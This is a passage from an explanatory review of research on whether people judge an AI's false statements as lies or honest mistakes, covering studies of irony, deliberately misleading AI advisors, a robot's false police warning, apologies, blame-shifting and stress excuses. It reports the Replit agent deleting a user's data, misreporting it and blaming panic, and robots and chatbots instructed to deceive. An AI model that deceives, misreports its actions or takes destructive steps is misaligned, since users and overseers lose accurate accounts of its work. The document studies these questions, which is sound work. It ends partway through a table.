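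The classifications also have weaknesses. The researchers did not preregister the study. Participants in the AI group rated how honest, genuine and reliable AI is before they read any dialogues, which may have made them more suspicious, while the human group gave these ratings afterwards. Rao and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the scripted replies may have sounded unnatural. Participants might have called such a reply a misunderstanding when it came from an AI but been reluctant to say so about a person.

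### Why the two results are compatible

The experiments measure different steps in the judgement. Kneer told participants what the speaker believed and asked whether the word "lie" applied. Rao and colleagues left participants to decide whether the speaker had understood the situation at all. People can use the same definition of lying for humans and machines but think one meets it more often than the other.

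Suppose listeners hear 100 false statements from a person and 100 from a chatbot, and conclude that the person knew the truth in 60 cases and the chatbot in 30. If they call 92% of the knowing falsehoods lies, as Kneer's participants did, they will count about 55 lies from the person and 28 from the chatbot. The figures of 60 and 30 are invented, but they show how listeners could accuse the person of lying much more often while applying the same standard to both.

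Irony is an imperfect substitute for lying, however, because an ironic speaker wants the listener to notice that the statement is false and a liar does not. Someone might doubt that a chatbot can make a joke and still suspect it of lying about a deleted file. The participants also had no option to classify a reply as a lie, so the 39% figure does not estimate how often people would excuse a chatbot's contradictions as errors.

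Irony and lying both normally require the speaker to believe that the literal statement is false. Participants who chose "misunderstanding" were denying that the AI had this belief. People who denied it in a case of possible lying would have to explain the statement as an honest error or as indifference to truth.

When the Replit agent told Lemkin that "something" had cleared his data, he, like Rao's participants, had no narrator to tell him what the agent thought. A log showing that the agent had just read the record of its own command would have put him closer to the position of Kneer's participants, and he would probably have been readier to call the statement a lie.

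### Human-likeness and expected errors

The research on robots that Rao and colleagues review broadly supports the idea that people see more intent in a machine the more it resembles a human. People more often explain a robot's behaviour by beliefs and desires if it looks human, or if it uses eye contact, gestures and emotional expressions. Brain activity associated with thinking about other minds also increases the more a robot resembles a human.

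A chatbot usually communicates only in words. These can pass for a person's, but people may still register a difference. Rao and colleagues describe a brain-imaging study in which participants did not distinguish a chatbot from a human in their ratings, although a computer program could identify from their brain activity which one they had been dealing with.

One older result does not fit the idea that people see more intent in more human-like machines. Akira Utsumi and colleagues found that people rated irony from a simple computer system, built before large language models, as about as intentional as irony from a human. The idea predicts a lower rating for such a simple system. Rao and colleagues suggest that people once applied social habits to computers without thinking, or attributed the machine's words to its programmer, whereas a sophisticated chatbot makes them consider what it understands.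 The two studies also differed in language, design and type of irony, and any of these differences could explain the discrepancy.

People's reactions also depend on the kind of error. In an earlier experiment by the same group, participants read sentences containing errors of meaning or grammar and were told that either a language model or a human had written them. When participants thought the model had written a sentence, their brain response was weaker for errors of meaning and stronger for errors of grammar. The researchers suggest that people expect a language model to be unreliable about facts but to write correctly.

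If that is right, a contradiction between two factual answers is a fault people already expect from a chatbot. They would treat the chatbot like the noisy speaker in the earlier calculation, and the contradiction would do little to make them suspect a lie. They would be more suspicious of a conflict they don't expect, such as a false report about a command the system ran a moment earlier. The experiment did not test this prediction, since it used isolated sentences and did not ask about lying.

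A more human-like system could therefore raise suspicion because people might credit it with more aims, or because they might think it too competent to have made the error innocently. Kneer proposed varying the robot's appearance in his vignette, which would test the first possibility. Testing the second would require varying how reliable the robot was said to be.

### Mistaken, or told to mislead

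Repeated wrong answers give people more evidence about an AI than a single odd reply does. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that created this situation. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, then discussed five of them with an advisor. In the first three experiments, the advisor was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for an assigned answer and allowed to make false statements.

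In the main comparison, the advisor got the first four questions either all right or all wrong. On the fifth question it always disagreed with the participant, and Jones and colleagues measured how often participants then adopted its answer. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

| Fifth question | Correct answers revealed? | Followed an advisor that had been right four times | Followed an advisor that had been wrong four times |
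|---|---|---|---|
| One the participant was unsure about (Experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the participant was unsure about (Experiment 2) | No | 90% | 89% |
| One the participant had confidently answered correctly (Experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One the participant had confidently answered correctly (Experiment 3) | No | 38% | 48% |

The figures for Experiment 3 come from participants who had full conversations with the advisor. Others saw only a one-line hint, which persuaded far fewer of them.

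Participants who learned the answers relied less on the advisor that had been wrong. Those who did not learn them followed it about as often as they followed the accurate one, and the ten-point difference in the last row could be due to chance. Jones and colleagues had expected participants to pick up indirect clues to unreliability, including contradictions in what the advisor said, but any such clues had no measurable effect on the final decision. This fits the tendency Levine describes to believe others by default, which may be especially strong with an AI. In the fourth experiment, participants who disagreed with their advisor in the first conversation adopted its answer 83% of the time when the advisor was an AI (GPT-5) and 50% of the time when it was another participant.

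After the conversations, Jones and colleagues asked two questions that come close to the choice between an error and a lie. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely it was that the advisor had made errors or had incorrect information, and how likely it was that someone had intentionally instructed it to argue for a wrong answer. These are the average ratings from Experiment 1, which also included an advisor that was right about two of the first four questions.

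| Advisor's record on the first four questions | Made errors or had incorrect information | Intentionally instructed to argue for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right about all four | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Right about two | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Wrong about all four | 5.7 | 5.9 |

As the advisor's record got worse, participants found ignorance and malice more likely as explanations, and to almost the same extent. Jones and colleagues had instructed the model to mislead, so they conclude that people are poor at telling the two apart.

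The participants had some evidence of malice. An advisor that guessed at random would get all four two-choice questions wrong only one time in 16. But many of the questions were tricky, with people averaging about 49% correct, so an honest advisor that shared common misconceptions could also have gotten all four wrong. Participants who rated both explanations highly were not contradicting themselves, because an advisor can follow a dishonest instruction and also have its facts wrong.

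The second question also does not measure whether participants thought the AI itself intended to deceive. A participant could be certain that someone had instructed the model to mislead her and still think the model had no aims of its own. The setting may have encouraged participants to suspect this kind of instruction, since the consent form said the study involved some deception and participants were warned that the advisor might not always be correct. People who use a chatbot at home have no experimenter to suspect, though they may well suspect the company that runs it.

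Evidence is mixed on whether people suspect an AI of deception when they haven't learned the right answers. In Experiment 3, participants who talked to the always-wrong advisor were more likely to think someone had instructed it to mislead them than participants who talked to the accurate one, even though nobody had told them the answers. Experiment 2 found no such difference. Suspicion did not reliably keep participants in Experiment 3 from being misled, since 48% of those with the always-wrong advisor still abandoned a correct answer they had been confident in.

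Experiment 4 included both AI and human advisors. The human advisors were other participants, and the researchers told them, like the AI, which answer to defend. When the advisor had been right about only half of the first four questions, the average rating for deliberate instruction was 4.8 for the AI and 4.4 for the human, and the average rating for error was 4.3 for the AI and 4.6 for the human. The researchers found no significant difference between AI and human advisors on either question. In the irony study, by contrast, people chose error more often for an AI. However, Experiment 4 is weak evidence of how people judge an advisor they know to be human, because 53% of those who had talked to a human thought they had been talking to an AI.

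Across the four experiments, the AI advisor plainly contradicted itself by giving up its position in 4% of conversations, usually when it was defending a false answer and the participant resisted. When it did so in a disagreement, only 8% of participants adopted the answer it had first argued for, compared with 71% when it held firm. It is unknown whether these reversals made the advisor look dishonest, because participants rated their advisor only once, after all five conversations.

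### Blame for the company

Someone who believes a chatbot has followed an instruction to mislead will probably look for whoever gave the instruction. In *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025), ordinary users also tended to hold people more responsible than the program. Zhan, Xu and colleagues surveyed 220 people in Britain and the United States and interviewed 12 of them. All had used ChatGPT in the previous six months and said it had given them deceptive answers.

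"Deceptive" had a broad meaning in this survey. The most common examples were oversimplified answers, which 54% of participants had encountered, and outdated information, which 42% had. Neither implies that ChatGPT was trying to mislead anyone. Zhan and colleagues borrow the phrase "banal deception" from the media scholar Simone Natale for cases in which people form false beliefs because of how a technology presents information and how they tend to interpret it. The machine needs no motive, though its designers may set up the interaction in a way that takes advantage of those tendencies.

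In a preprint, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked 220 participants who was responsible for ChatGPT's potentially misleading output. Its designers or creators were named by 111 participants (50.45%), ChatGPT itself by 47 (21.36%), and users by 22 (10%). In the interviews, people also held the platforms that host the technology responsible.

These figures seem to conflict with Kneer's finding that people blame a lying robot as much as a lying human. But Kneer asked only how much blame Ken deserved. His participants could not also blame the hotel or the robot's manufacturer, and they might have blamed the hotel heavily if he had asked. The survey participants chose among several parties. Most of the AI answers they had in mind were also probably incomplete or out of date rather than deliberately false, and people more readily hold a machine responsible when they are told that it knew better.

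People can also hold someone responsible without thinking they meant to deceive, as the charge of carelessness against Replit showed. The 111 people who named the designers may have blamed them for deception, for carelessness or just for building the product. So the survey shows whom people hold responsible for misleading answers, but not whether they think anybody lied.

The Scientific American article warned that blaming the machine could reduce the blame placed on the people behind it, and Kneer cites experimental support for this. In his work with Stuart, people who blamed an artificial agent were more lenient toward the humans who had used it. He is concerned that firms or political campaigns could benefit in the same way by spreading falsehoods through a chatbot.

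In the survey by Zhan and colleagues, whom people held responsible varied with their education and with how often they thought they received deceptive information, but not with their age, gender or how often they used ChatGPT. Encountering more false answers may lead people to shift the blame, but associations in a single survey do not show that it does. The survey also left out anyone who had never noticed a misleading answer, a group that may include both people who trust chatbots completely and people who rarely use them.

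Zhan and colleagues report that after receiving deceptive answers from ChatGPT, 54.1% of participants kept using it as before, 38.6% used it less and 7.3% stopped. Only 8.64% always checked its answers. Some interviewees became more cautious after noticing inaccuracies, while others came to trust ChatGPT more as they found it useful. Continued use does not show that participants thought the false answers were innocent, because people may keep using a tool they consider unreliable if it saves them time.

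## What happens when the AI says it made a mistake

When an AI blames a false statement on a mistake, it gives the listener a reason to doubt its ability rather than its honesty. In experiments with robots and chatbots, admitting fault usually preserves more trust than denying it or blaming someone else. But most of these experiments measured trust, liking or preference, and people may trust a system again without changing their minds about whether it lied.

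### Competence and integrity violations

Trust in someone depends partly on their ability and partly on their integrity. If a builder gives a customer false information about her tiles, she may decide that he mixed up two orders, or that he lied to keep her quiet. Psychologists call a breach of trust a competence violation when people attribute it to inability, and an integrity violation when they attribute it to dishonesty. By saying he made a mistake, the builder encourages her to see a competence violation.

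A speaker accused of lying has good reason to say it was a mistake. In 2004, Peter Kim and colleagues found that, between people, apologies repaired trust better than denials after competence violations, while denials worked better after integrity violations. One likely reason is that people forgive a single failure of skill, since capable people have bad days, but think a single lie reveals a lot about someone's character. An error excuse uses the more effective response to each violation, since the speaker denies being dishonest and apologises for being incompetent.

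Denying the act is riskier than calling it a mistake, because evidence may turn up. Kim and colleagues found that when evidence of guilt emerged later, people trusted those who had apologised more than those who had denied the act. An AI agent's command log can also disprove a denial, but it usually doesn't rule out a mistake, because it doesn't show what the agent had represented as true.

In *I Don't Believe You* (2019), 82 people played a competitive game against a robot that promised not to use a power-up against them, used it anyway and then either apologised or denied responsibility. The researchers also varied whether the broken promise looked like a failure of competence or of integrity. Participants retaliated more when the robot denied responsibility for a failure of integrity, even though that combination had worked well between people. However, they had just seen the robot break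 its promise, so the denial may have looked like a second lie. The study measured retaliation and trust, which are only indirect signs of whether people thought the robot had meant to deceive them.

People also judge a robot's honesty separately from its performance. *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023) describes an experiment in Denmark that used a questionnaire to score moral trust and performance trust separately. After the robot broke participants' trust, moral trust fell significantly (p = 0.003), but performance trust did not change significantly (p = 0.07). Overall trust rose again after the robot tried to repair it. We can't tell from overall trust whether people again thought the robot was honest or only that it was useful, and many studies of AI apologies report only overall trust.

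### A robot that lied about the police

Most studies of machine apologies involve a machine that fails, but Kantwon Rogers, Reiden Webber and Ayanna Howard of Georgia Tech programmed one to deceive people in a driving simulation study published in 2023. According to the university's account on SciTechDaily, participants read that they were rushing a friend to hospital in a robot-assisted car, and that the friend would die if they took too long. When they started the engine, the robot said, "My sensors detect police up ahead," and advised them to stay under the 20-mph speed limit.

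At the hospital, participants learned that no police had been on the way. Following the text, they then asked the robot why it had given them false information. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of five replies.

| Reply | What the robot said | Admits deception? |
|---|---|---|
| Basic apology | "I am sorry that I deceived you." | Yes |
| Emotional apology | It was "very sorry from the bottom of my heart" and asked the driver to forgive the deception. | Yes |
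| Explanation | It was sorry, but had expected reckless driving from someone in "an unstable emotional state" and thought deception had the best chance of slowing the driver down. | Yes |
| Bare apology | "I am sorry." | No |
| No apology | "You have arrived at your destination." | No |

The researchers recruited 341 people online and 20 in person, and had 100 online participants drive without a robot for comparison. The false warning had a large effect on behaviour. A review by Esposito, Rossi and Rossi, *Deception in HRI and its Implications* (HRI means human-robot interaction), reports that 45% of participants obeyed the robot in person and 31% online. Many of the in-person participants said they had thought the robot knew more about the situation than they did.

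Participants filled in a trust questionnaire before the drive and again after the robot's reply. Trust fell whatever the robot said. Among the online participants, it fell least after a bare "I am sorry", compared with three replies that admitted deception and one that ignored the question. Of the three that admitted deception, the one that explained the reason reduced trust least. The laboratory sample was too small to compare the replies, with about four people for each.

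Esposito and colleagues describe the main result the opposite way, writing that the bare apology left trust significantly lower than the other replies did. The reversal may come from their table of results, which lists the change in trust as significantly lower after the bare apology. Trust fell in every group, so a smaller change would mean a smaller loss. They also write that only 11% of those who drove without a robot broke the speed limit, but the comparison makes sense only if 11% kept to it. The university's version is more likely to be right, because Rogers and Webber both try to explain why the bare apology succeeded.

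### Whether people assume a machine has made an error

According to Rogers, people already assume that false information from a robot is a system error. An apology that does not mention deception leaves that assumption in place. Webber went further and said that people do not yet understand that robots can deceive, so someone has to tell them explicitly when it has happened.

The trust scores fit this explanation, but they would also fit a weaker one, that participants thought an error and a lie equally likely. Trust would still have fallen further after the robot admitted deceiving them than after a bare apology, because the admission would have confirmed the lie. The result therefore shows that participants were not already sure the robot had lied, but not that the possibility had never occurred to them. Asking them why they thought the robot had mentioned the police would have helped to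 separate the two explanations, but the outcomes in the review are speeding and trust.

The reply that ignored the question did not admit deception either, so participants who heard it could also have gone on assuming an error. If only that assumption mattered, trust should have held up equally well in both groups. The apology itself seems to have helped, perhaps because it accepted fault, or perhaps because "You have arrived at your destination" is an evasive answer to a direct question.

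The robot did not blame an error in any of the five replies, so anyone who believed its sensors had given a false reading inferred that themselves. A sixth reply that blamed the sensors would have shown whether stating the excuse protects trust better than leaving people to infer it.

An older experiment by Elaine Short and colleagues supports Rogers's explanation more directly, because it comes closer to measuring perceived intent than a trust score does. As Esposito and colleagues describe it, 73 university students played rock-paper-scissors against a robot named Nico, which sometimes cheated. In one version it misreported its move, and in another it changed its hand gesture after seeing the student's. Students who saw the gesture change called it cheating and used active verbs that implied the robot wanted to win. Those who heard the false report more often called it a mistake or a design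 flaw. This suggests that people are especially ready to treat a robot's false words as an error.

Short's study dates from 2010, when few people had talked to a machine that could hold a conversation. In the 2026 experiments with a consistently wrong AI advisor, participants thought it about as likely that someone had instructed the advisor to mislead them as that it had made errors. In a game that Esposito and colleagues review, a robot secretly evened out the players' wins, and the more the 24 students suspected deceit, the more strongly they agreed that the robot was malfunctioning. So people may assume an error at first, but they don't always treat error and deceit as alternatives, and an excuse that makes one more believable may not change how believable the other is.

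### Explaining the mistake

Chatbots often explain what went wrong when they apologise for a mistake. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) tested whether people prefer apologies that include an explanation. They showed 162 people, recruited through Prolific, a site that supplies research participants, conversations in which a fictional user called Alice catches a chatbot making a mistake.

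The chatbot made one of three mistakes. In the first, it suggested nursing or teaching after Alice said she liked problem-solving and teamwork, and she asked whether it would have told a boy the same. In the second, it cited an article on mindfulness that does not exist. In the third, it gave a reservation time that looked wrong, possibly because of confusion over time zones.

Participants then chose between two apologies at a time, drawn from three types. A rote apology was a plain "I'm sorry". An explanatory apology described how the mistake happened, and an empathic apology focused on the harm to Alice and expressed regret and sympathy. Each participant compared every pair of apologies for every kind of mistake, making nine choices in total. The same correction followed each apology.

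People generally preferred explanatory apologies, but after the gender stereotype they favoured empathic ones, which acknowledged how Alice might feel. They had no clear preference after the invented article, although they considered the fault serious. Ashktorab and colleagues take the lack of preference as a sign that users were unsure what to make of the fault.

The invented article looks more like a lie than the other two mistakes. The reference came with authors, a journal, a volume and page numbers, and that much detail is harder to explain as an ordinary slip than a wrong time is. This may be why participants did not prefer explanations in that case, though the study did not test that. Participants also had no chance to say whether they believed the explanations or thought the chatbot had meant to deceive Alice. They might have picked the fuller apology simply because it was more informative,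 and they were judging an apology to a fictional user whose problem the chatbot then solved.

Companies' chatbots tend to use shorter messages. *Seeking empathy or suggesting a solution* (Haupt, Rozumowski and colleagues, 2023) looked at 101 chatbots and found that after a failure most proposed a solution, appealed for the user's sympathy or displayed a simple error message. In three experiments, proposing a solution made a chatbot seem more competent, and appealing for sympathy made it seem warmer. Which worked better depended on what users blamed for the failure and how often the chatbot had failed. The experiments measured users' satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again. The chatbots had mostly failed to answer properly, so users had little reason to suspect a lie.

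Any of these replies may become less effective with repetition. The University of Michigan's *Robots who goof* describes an experiment in which 164 people checked the work of a robot that loaded boxes onto a conveyor belt and sometimes picked the wrong one. The robot might apologise ("I'm sorry I got the wrong box"), explain ("I see that was the wrong serial number"), deny the mistake or promise to do better, and the researchers studied how this affected its perceived ability, honesty and concern for the person. *When Robots Say No* (2025) reports that Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert tested these strategies over several violations and found that none fully restored trust in the robot's integrity. According to *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), trust drops more sharply when a robot breaks a promise to improve than after simpler attempts to repair it.

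The first time an AI says it made a mistake, a listener can treat the mistake as a lapse. By the fifth time, a listener who believes the excuse may still think the AI is honest, but has little reason to rely on it because it makes so many mistakes.

### Accepting blame or passing it on

An AI can blame a mistake on itself (internal attribution) or on something outside it, such as another person or a faulty source (external attribution). In *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors*, Chen, Luo and Yin compared the two with 512 people in China. Participants read a dialogue in which an AI doctor gave advice that conflicted with what they already knew, then tried to make up for the failure. Trust recovered more when the AI doctor took responsibility than when it blamed external causes.

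Chen and colleagues explain this by citing research from 2006 on trust between people. Someone who accepts blame for a failure of competence shows integrity and suggests that they will correct the behaviour. The second reason doesn't apply well to chatbots. A chatbot may accept blame today and make the same mistake in another conversation tomorrow, because developers usually have to change the system before its behaviour changes permanently.

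Several other experiments favour accepting blame. In *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, 37 people rated AI agents that apologised sincerely and took the blame as more intelligent, more likeable and better at recovering from errors than agents that blamed others. The study varied how sincere the apology sounded, but the reported ratings cover the agent's qualities, not its intentions. Zhang (2021), an online experiment with 743 observations, compared responses to robots' technical failures, including apologies in which the robot blamed itself, apologies in which it blamed something else, denial, and no attempt to repair trust. According to *WSM-Aware HRI*, research of this kind shows that apologies accepting blame can do better than denial, which in some conditions did worse than saying nothing.

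Blaming an innocent person seems to make people doubt a robot's integrity but not its ability. Esposito and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which a robot denied its own mistake and blamed its human partner. Participants then gave the robot fewer tokens in a game that measures trust, and rated it less trustworthy, friendly, kind and responsible, but not significantly less intelligent. An error excuse is supposed to do the reverse, making the robot seem less able but still honest. However, with only 14 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a change in perceived intelligence.

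Blame may work differently depending on how human an agent seems. In *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust*, Kim and Song had 193 people play an investment game with advice from either a human-like or a machine-like AI. According to Ashktorab and colleagues, the human-like agent regained more trust by blaming itself, and the machine-like agent by blaming external causes. Chen and colleagues agree about the machine-like agent, but in one passage they say the human-like agent also regained more trust by blaming external causes. If Ashktorab and colleagues are right, people may want a human-like agent to take responsibility but accept that an otherwise accurate machine received bad information.

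Internal and external blame are also harder to separate for a chatbot. In one apology in the experiment with Alice, the chatbot attributed the career advice to stereotypes in its training data. That places the fault within the chatbot, but its developers chose the data, so a user could hear the apology as admitting fault or as blaming the company.

### What a plea of mistake is worth as evidence

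These experiments show how people react to excuses, but not how much an excuse should change their minds. Extending the earlier calculation can answer that. In that calculation, 130 speakers had contradicted themselves, 40 of them liars and 90 honest, so the probability of a lie was 31%.

Suppose the listener now asks each of them for an explanation, and that 60% of the liars and 80% of the honest speakers plead a mistake. These figures are again illustrative. The pleas come from 24 liars and 72 honest speakers, so the probability that someone who pleads a mistake is lying is 24/96, or 25%. The same result follows from the odds:

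odds of a lie after the excuse = 4/9 × (0.6 ÷ 0.8) = 1/3

The excuse lowers the probability of a lie by only six percentage points, because liars have as much reason to offer it as honest speakers do. A missing excuse is more informative in this example. Of the 34 speakers who did not say they had made a mistake, 16 were liars, so the probability of a lie is 47%.

An excuse is weak evidence of honesty when a liar can offer it as easily as an honest speaker. People take at least some risk when they claim a mistake, since a builder who keeps saying he mixed up the orders will lose customers. A chatbot takes no such risk. *Beyond bullshit* argues that chatbots produce apologies simply because they echo the kinds of things people say. If a chatbot claims a mistake whenever a user objects, whether or not it lied, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability of a lie stays at 31%.

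People's trust does not follow this arithmetic closely. In the driving simulation, "I am sorry" preserved more trust than any other reply, though it did not explain why the robot had given a false warning. The timing of an apology also affects trust. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2016) tested a robot that had made a mistake before guiding people through a simulated office evacuation. Among 319 participants, an apology or a promise to do better could repair trust if it came when the robot next asked people to trust it, but not if it came immediately after the mistake. The later apology was no better as evidence, but it may have been fresher in people's minds when they had to decide.

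### What makes an excuse more convincing

A listener learns more from an excuse that liars would find hard to imitate. The table uses invented figures to apply the same calculation to other responses from the 130 speakers.

| What happens after the contradiction | Share of liars | Share of honest speakers | Probability of a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker pleads a mistake without details | 60% | 80% | 25% |
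| The speaker names a cause and the listener confirms it | 5% | 50% | 4% |
| The speaker corrects the statement before anyone notices | 5% | 30% | 7% |
| The speaker names a cause and the listener finds it is false | 20% | 4% | 69% |

When an AI gives a specific cause for its mistake, the explanation is useful because people can check whether it is false. "I was reading last year's price list" is false if the system had only this year's list, while "I made a mistake" is compatible with almost anything. The cause also has to account for the particular statement. A chatbot that had an old price list could still have given the wrong delivery date for some other reason.

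The last row of the table calls for more caution when the speaker is an AI, because an honest person usually knows roughly why they made a mistake. If a chatbot can give a false account of its mistake without internally representing it as false, refuting that account is much weaker evidence of lying. If 20% of liars and 20% of honest speakers gave accounts that were refuted, the probability of lying would stay at 31%.

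A correction gives the user the right answer, but it is not always evidence of honesty. *AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) lists proposing a repair and carrying it out as separate parts of an apology, and only the second gives the user something to check. The source of the correct answer also matters. If a chatbot corrects itself after opening a document it had not read before, that supports its claim that it had lacked the information. If it gives the right answer as soon as the user objects, with nothing new to go on, it may have had the information all along. Missing information is then a poor excuse, though the first answer could still have been a chance error.

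A correction is stronger evidence of an honest mistake when it comes before anyone has noticed the problem, because a liar who wants to be believed has little reason to undo the lie. It isn't conclusive, since a liar who expects to be caught may confess early to get credit for it. Trained confessions, like those OpenAI has been testing, are useful to the extent that a model makes them when, and only when, something has gone wrong. Developers could test this by planting errors and counting how many the model reports.

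The Replit agent's confession was true, but it was weak evidence of honesty because Lemkin's question had prompted it. Missing documentation is a better excuse for the agent's statement about rollback, because someone with access to Replit's systems could check it. They would need to find out which documents the agent could read that day, and whether it answers correctly about rollback when given the missing documentation.

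## What happens when the AI blames stress, panic or pressure

Someone who blames stress for a false statement is claiming that they could not control its cause. This excuse can work well between people, since most listeners have been under stress themselves and don't think anyone chooses it. An AI faces a further difficulty, because its users may not believe that it can feel stress.

### Why stress excuses a person

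The psychologist Bernard Weiner (2018) reviews his research on how the cause people see behind a failure affects their feelings about it. He classifies causes by whether they are inside or outside the person (locus), lasting or temporary (stability), and within the person's control (controllability). Controllability matters most for blame. People get angry with a student who fails because he didn't study, but sympathise with one who fails because he lacks aptitude.

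A 2004 meta-analysis that Weiner co-wrote pooled 39 studies with more than 8,000 participants. The more control people thought someone had over a problem, the less sympathy (r = −0.48) and the more anger (r = 0.52) they felt toward that person. The studies were about helping people in need, so they support the link between control and emotion but do not show how people treat a suspected liar.

Weiner gives the example of Bill, who has to explain to his teacher why he missed a class. Bill will say that he was ill or that his grandmother died, not that he went to the beach. Excuses depend on a shared understanding of which explanations reduce anger. That understanding also makes them easy to fake, because a student who went to the beach knows what to say too.

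Stress, like illness, seems to be something that happens to a person. But Weiner does not discuss stress in his review, and he notes that people sometimes disagree about the properties of a cause. A customer might feel sorry for an overworked builder, or think he should not have taken on three jobs at once. Stress is also usually temporary, so the customer has some hope that the failure won't happen again. But if the builder panics every time she complains, she will start to see the panic as a lasting trait.

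As Mroz and Allen (2019) explain in *To Excuse or Not to Excuse*, an excuse in Weiner's model has to change what the listener sees as the cause before she decides whether the speaker was responsible. If she comes to see the act as uncontrollable or unintended, she may not hold him responsible. An apology reduces the anger she feels once she does hold him responsible. On this account, the excuse that a chatbot was under stress will have little effect on a user who has already decided that it is responsible for deceiving her.

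Mroz and Allen's own two studies were about people who arrived late to work meetings. An excuse did better than no explanation, but the studies did not clearly show whether it did better than an apology.

### Stress as the cause of an error or the motive for a lie

A builder who told a customer that her tiles had arrived when they hadn't could blame stress in two ways. He could say, "I was running three jobs that week and mixed up the deliveries," which is an error excuse, with stress as the reason for the error. Or he could say, "You were furious, so I panicked and told you they had arrived." That admits to a lie, because he knew the tiles had not arrived and wanted her to think they had.

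By Weiner's reasoning, the second excuse is also the weaker one. A frightened builder may not be able to control his panic, but he can still admit that he doesn't know where the tiles are. The customer might judge him less harshly than if he had lied for money, but she has no reason to stop calling it a lie.

In *Acceptance of External Versus Internal Excuses*, Wallis and Kleinke (1995) had men and women evaluate a student whose professor had caught him cheating on a make-up test. The student blamed something outside himself, blamed something about himself, or accepted responsibility. They predicted that people who think outside forces govern their lives would prefer the external excuse, and that people who feel in control would prefer the internal one. The results did not support this, apparently because any excuse was out of place once the professor had caught him in the act. An AI agent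 can be in much the same position when a command log shows what it did.

The Replit agent blamed panic for the deletion. When a speaker instead blames panic for a false statement, "I panicked" could mean either that they made a slip or that they were covering something up. A listener who already suspects a lie will probably take the panic as a motive.

The two excuses also differ as evidence. A claim to have been overloaded is no better evidence of a mistake than any other unsupported claim of one. When a person admits to lying out of panic, the admission is nearly conclusive evidence that they lied, because people rarely confess to lies they didn't tell. A false confession has no consequences for a chatbot, so a chatbot's admission is much weaker evidence.

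Stress can reasonably explain some inaccurate testimony by human witnesses. A 2004 meta-analysis by Kenneth Deffenbacher and colleagues found that high stress makes witnesses worse at recalling details of a crime and identifying the people involved. But a witness's fear during a robbery precedes all her accounts of it, so it explains gaps and errors in those accounts better than contradictions between them. For her accounts to conflict, something else has to change from one to the next. She may fill the gaps in a poor memory differently each time, or be calm in one interview and distressed in another. Stress during an interview isn't a sign of honesty, because lying witnesses can be frightened too.

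An AI that blamed stress for contradicting itself would similarly need to explain what the stress was and why it affected one answer but not the other.

### Whether people think an AI can feel stress

Some versions of the excuse do not require feelings. A user can believe that a chatbot was overloaded in the way a busy website is, or that it was under pressure in the sense of having conflicting instructions. She would then treat the claim much like a report of a malfunction. (Whether pressure really changes what a model writes is a separate question.)

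If the pressure came from the user, however, the excuse passes some of the blame to her. Weiner points out that a cause can be outside one person's control but within someone else's. For example, a student is not to blame for a poor grade caused by noisy roommates, but the roommates may be. The robot that blamed its human partner for its own mistake lost trust by doing so.

Panic and fear require feelings. In 2007, Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner proposed that people judge two things about a mind: how well it can make plans and carry them out, which they called agency, and how much it can feel, which they called experience.

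Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, measured how much agency and experience people attribute to 14 AI systems and 12 other entities, including a rock, an ant and an adult human. The 975 participants matched the United States population by age, sex and ethnicity, and each saw a picture and a two-sentence description of 13 of the entities. They rated each entity's agency by how well it could pursue goals and exercise self-control, and its experience by how much it could feel physical or emotional pain and pleasure. The researchers also measured moral agency, partly by asking how much the entity would deserve to be held morally responsible for a bad outcome.

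| Average rating, from 0 to 100 | Lowest-rated AI | Highest-rated AI | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 22 (Jennie, a robot puppy) | 39 (Cicero, which plays the board game Diplomacy) | 94 |
| Experience | 5 (Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner) | 17 (Jennie) | 97 |
| Moral agency | 23 (Roomba) | 55 (a Tesla Full Self-Driving car) | 94 |

Participants rated ChatGPT's capacity for experience about the same as a rock's or a hard drive's. Even the robot puppy scored far below an ant. Replika, a companion chatbot, scored slightly higher than most of the AI systems, so people might be a little more willing to believe a claim of panic from Replika than from a coding agent.

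A panic excuse therefore depends on the capacity to feel, which is what people are least willing to credit to an AI. An accusation of lying depends mainly on agency, since a liar needs an aim but doesn't need to feel anything. Someone could consistently believe that an AI tried to deceive her and that it wasn't afraid.

These ratings are first impressions, and using a system may change them. Ladak and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated ChatGPT higher on both dimensions after seeing its responses to three short prompts. The descriptions may also have influenced participants, because Cicero was the highest-rated AI on agency and its description included its ability to use deceptive strategies. Some people are much more willing than the average participant to believe that an AI has feelings. In another survey that Ladak and colleagues cite, 10% of people in the United States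 thought that ChatGPT was sentient.

Convincing users that an AI has feelings might not help it avoid blame. Among the 14 systems, those rated higher on experience also tended to be rated higher on moral agency, and this association was about as strong as the one between agency and moral agency. The study cannot show that one perception causes the other, but a user who believes that an AI can panic might also hold it more responsible for what it did.

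### A robot that says it will be sore

No published experiment seems to have tested a chatbot that blames panic for a false answer. The closest one involved a robot that complained of feeling sore. In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (2024), Rosero, Dula and colleagues gave each of 498 people one of three short stories, each based on one of the philosopher John Danaher's types of robot deception.

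One story was about external state deception, which misrepresents something in the outside world. A robot cares for Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's disease, and when she asks about her husband, who died about three years ago, it tells her he will be home soon. Another was about hidden state deception, which conceals something the robot can do. A robot housekeeper in a holiday rental secretly films a guest while it cleans.

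The story closest to a stress excuse was about superficial state deception, in which a robot seems to have a capacity it lacks. A robot in a home goods store helps a worker named Anita carry a large couch. It tells her, "I'll be feeling really sore tomorrow," and complains about the pay. Anita is concerned, so she tells it to stop and asks another worker for help. The story states that the robot cannot have feelings.

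Participants first rated how far they approved of the robot's behaviour, then said whether it was deceptive and rated how deceptive it was.

| What the robot did | Called it deceptive | Not sure | Average deceptiveness (0 to 100) | Average approval (−100 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
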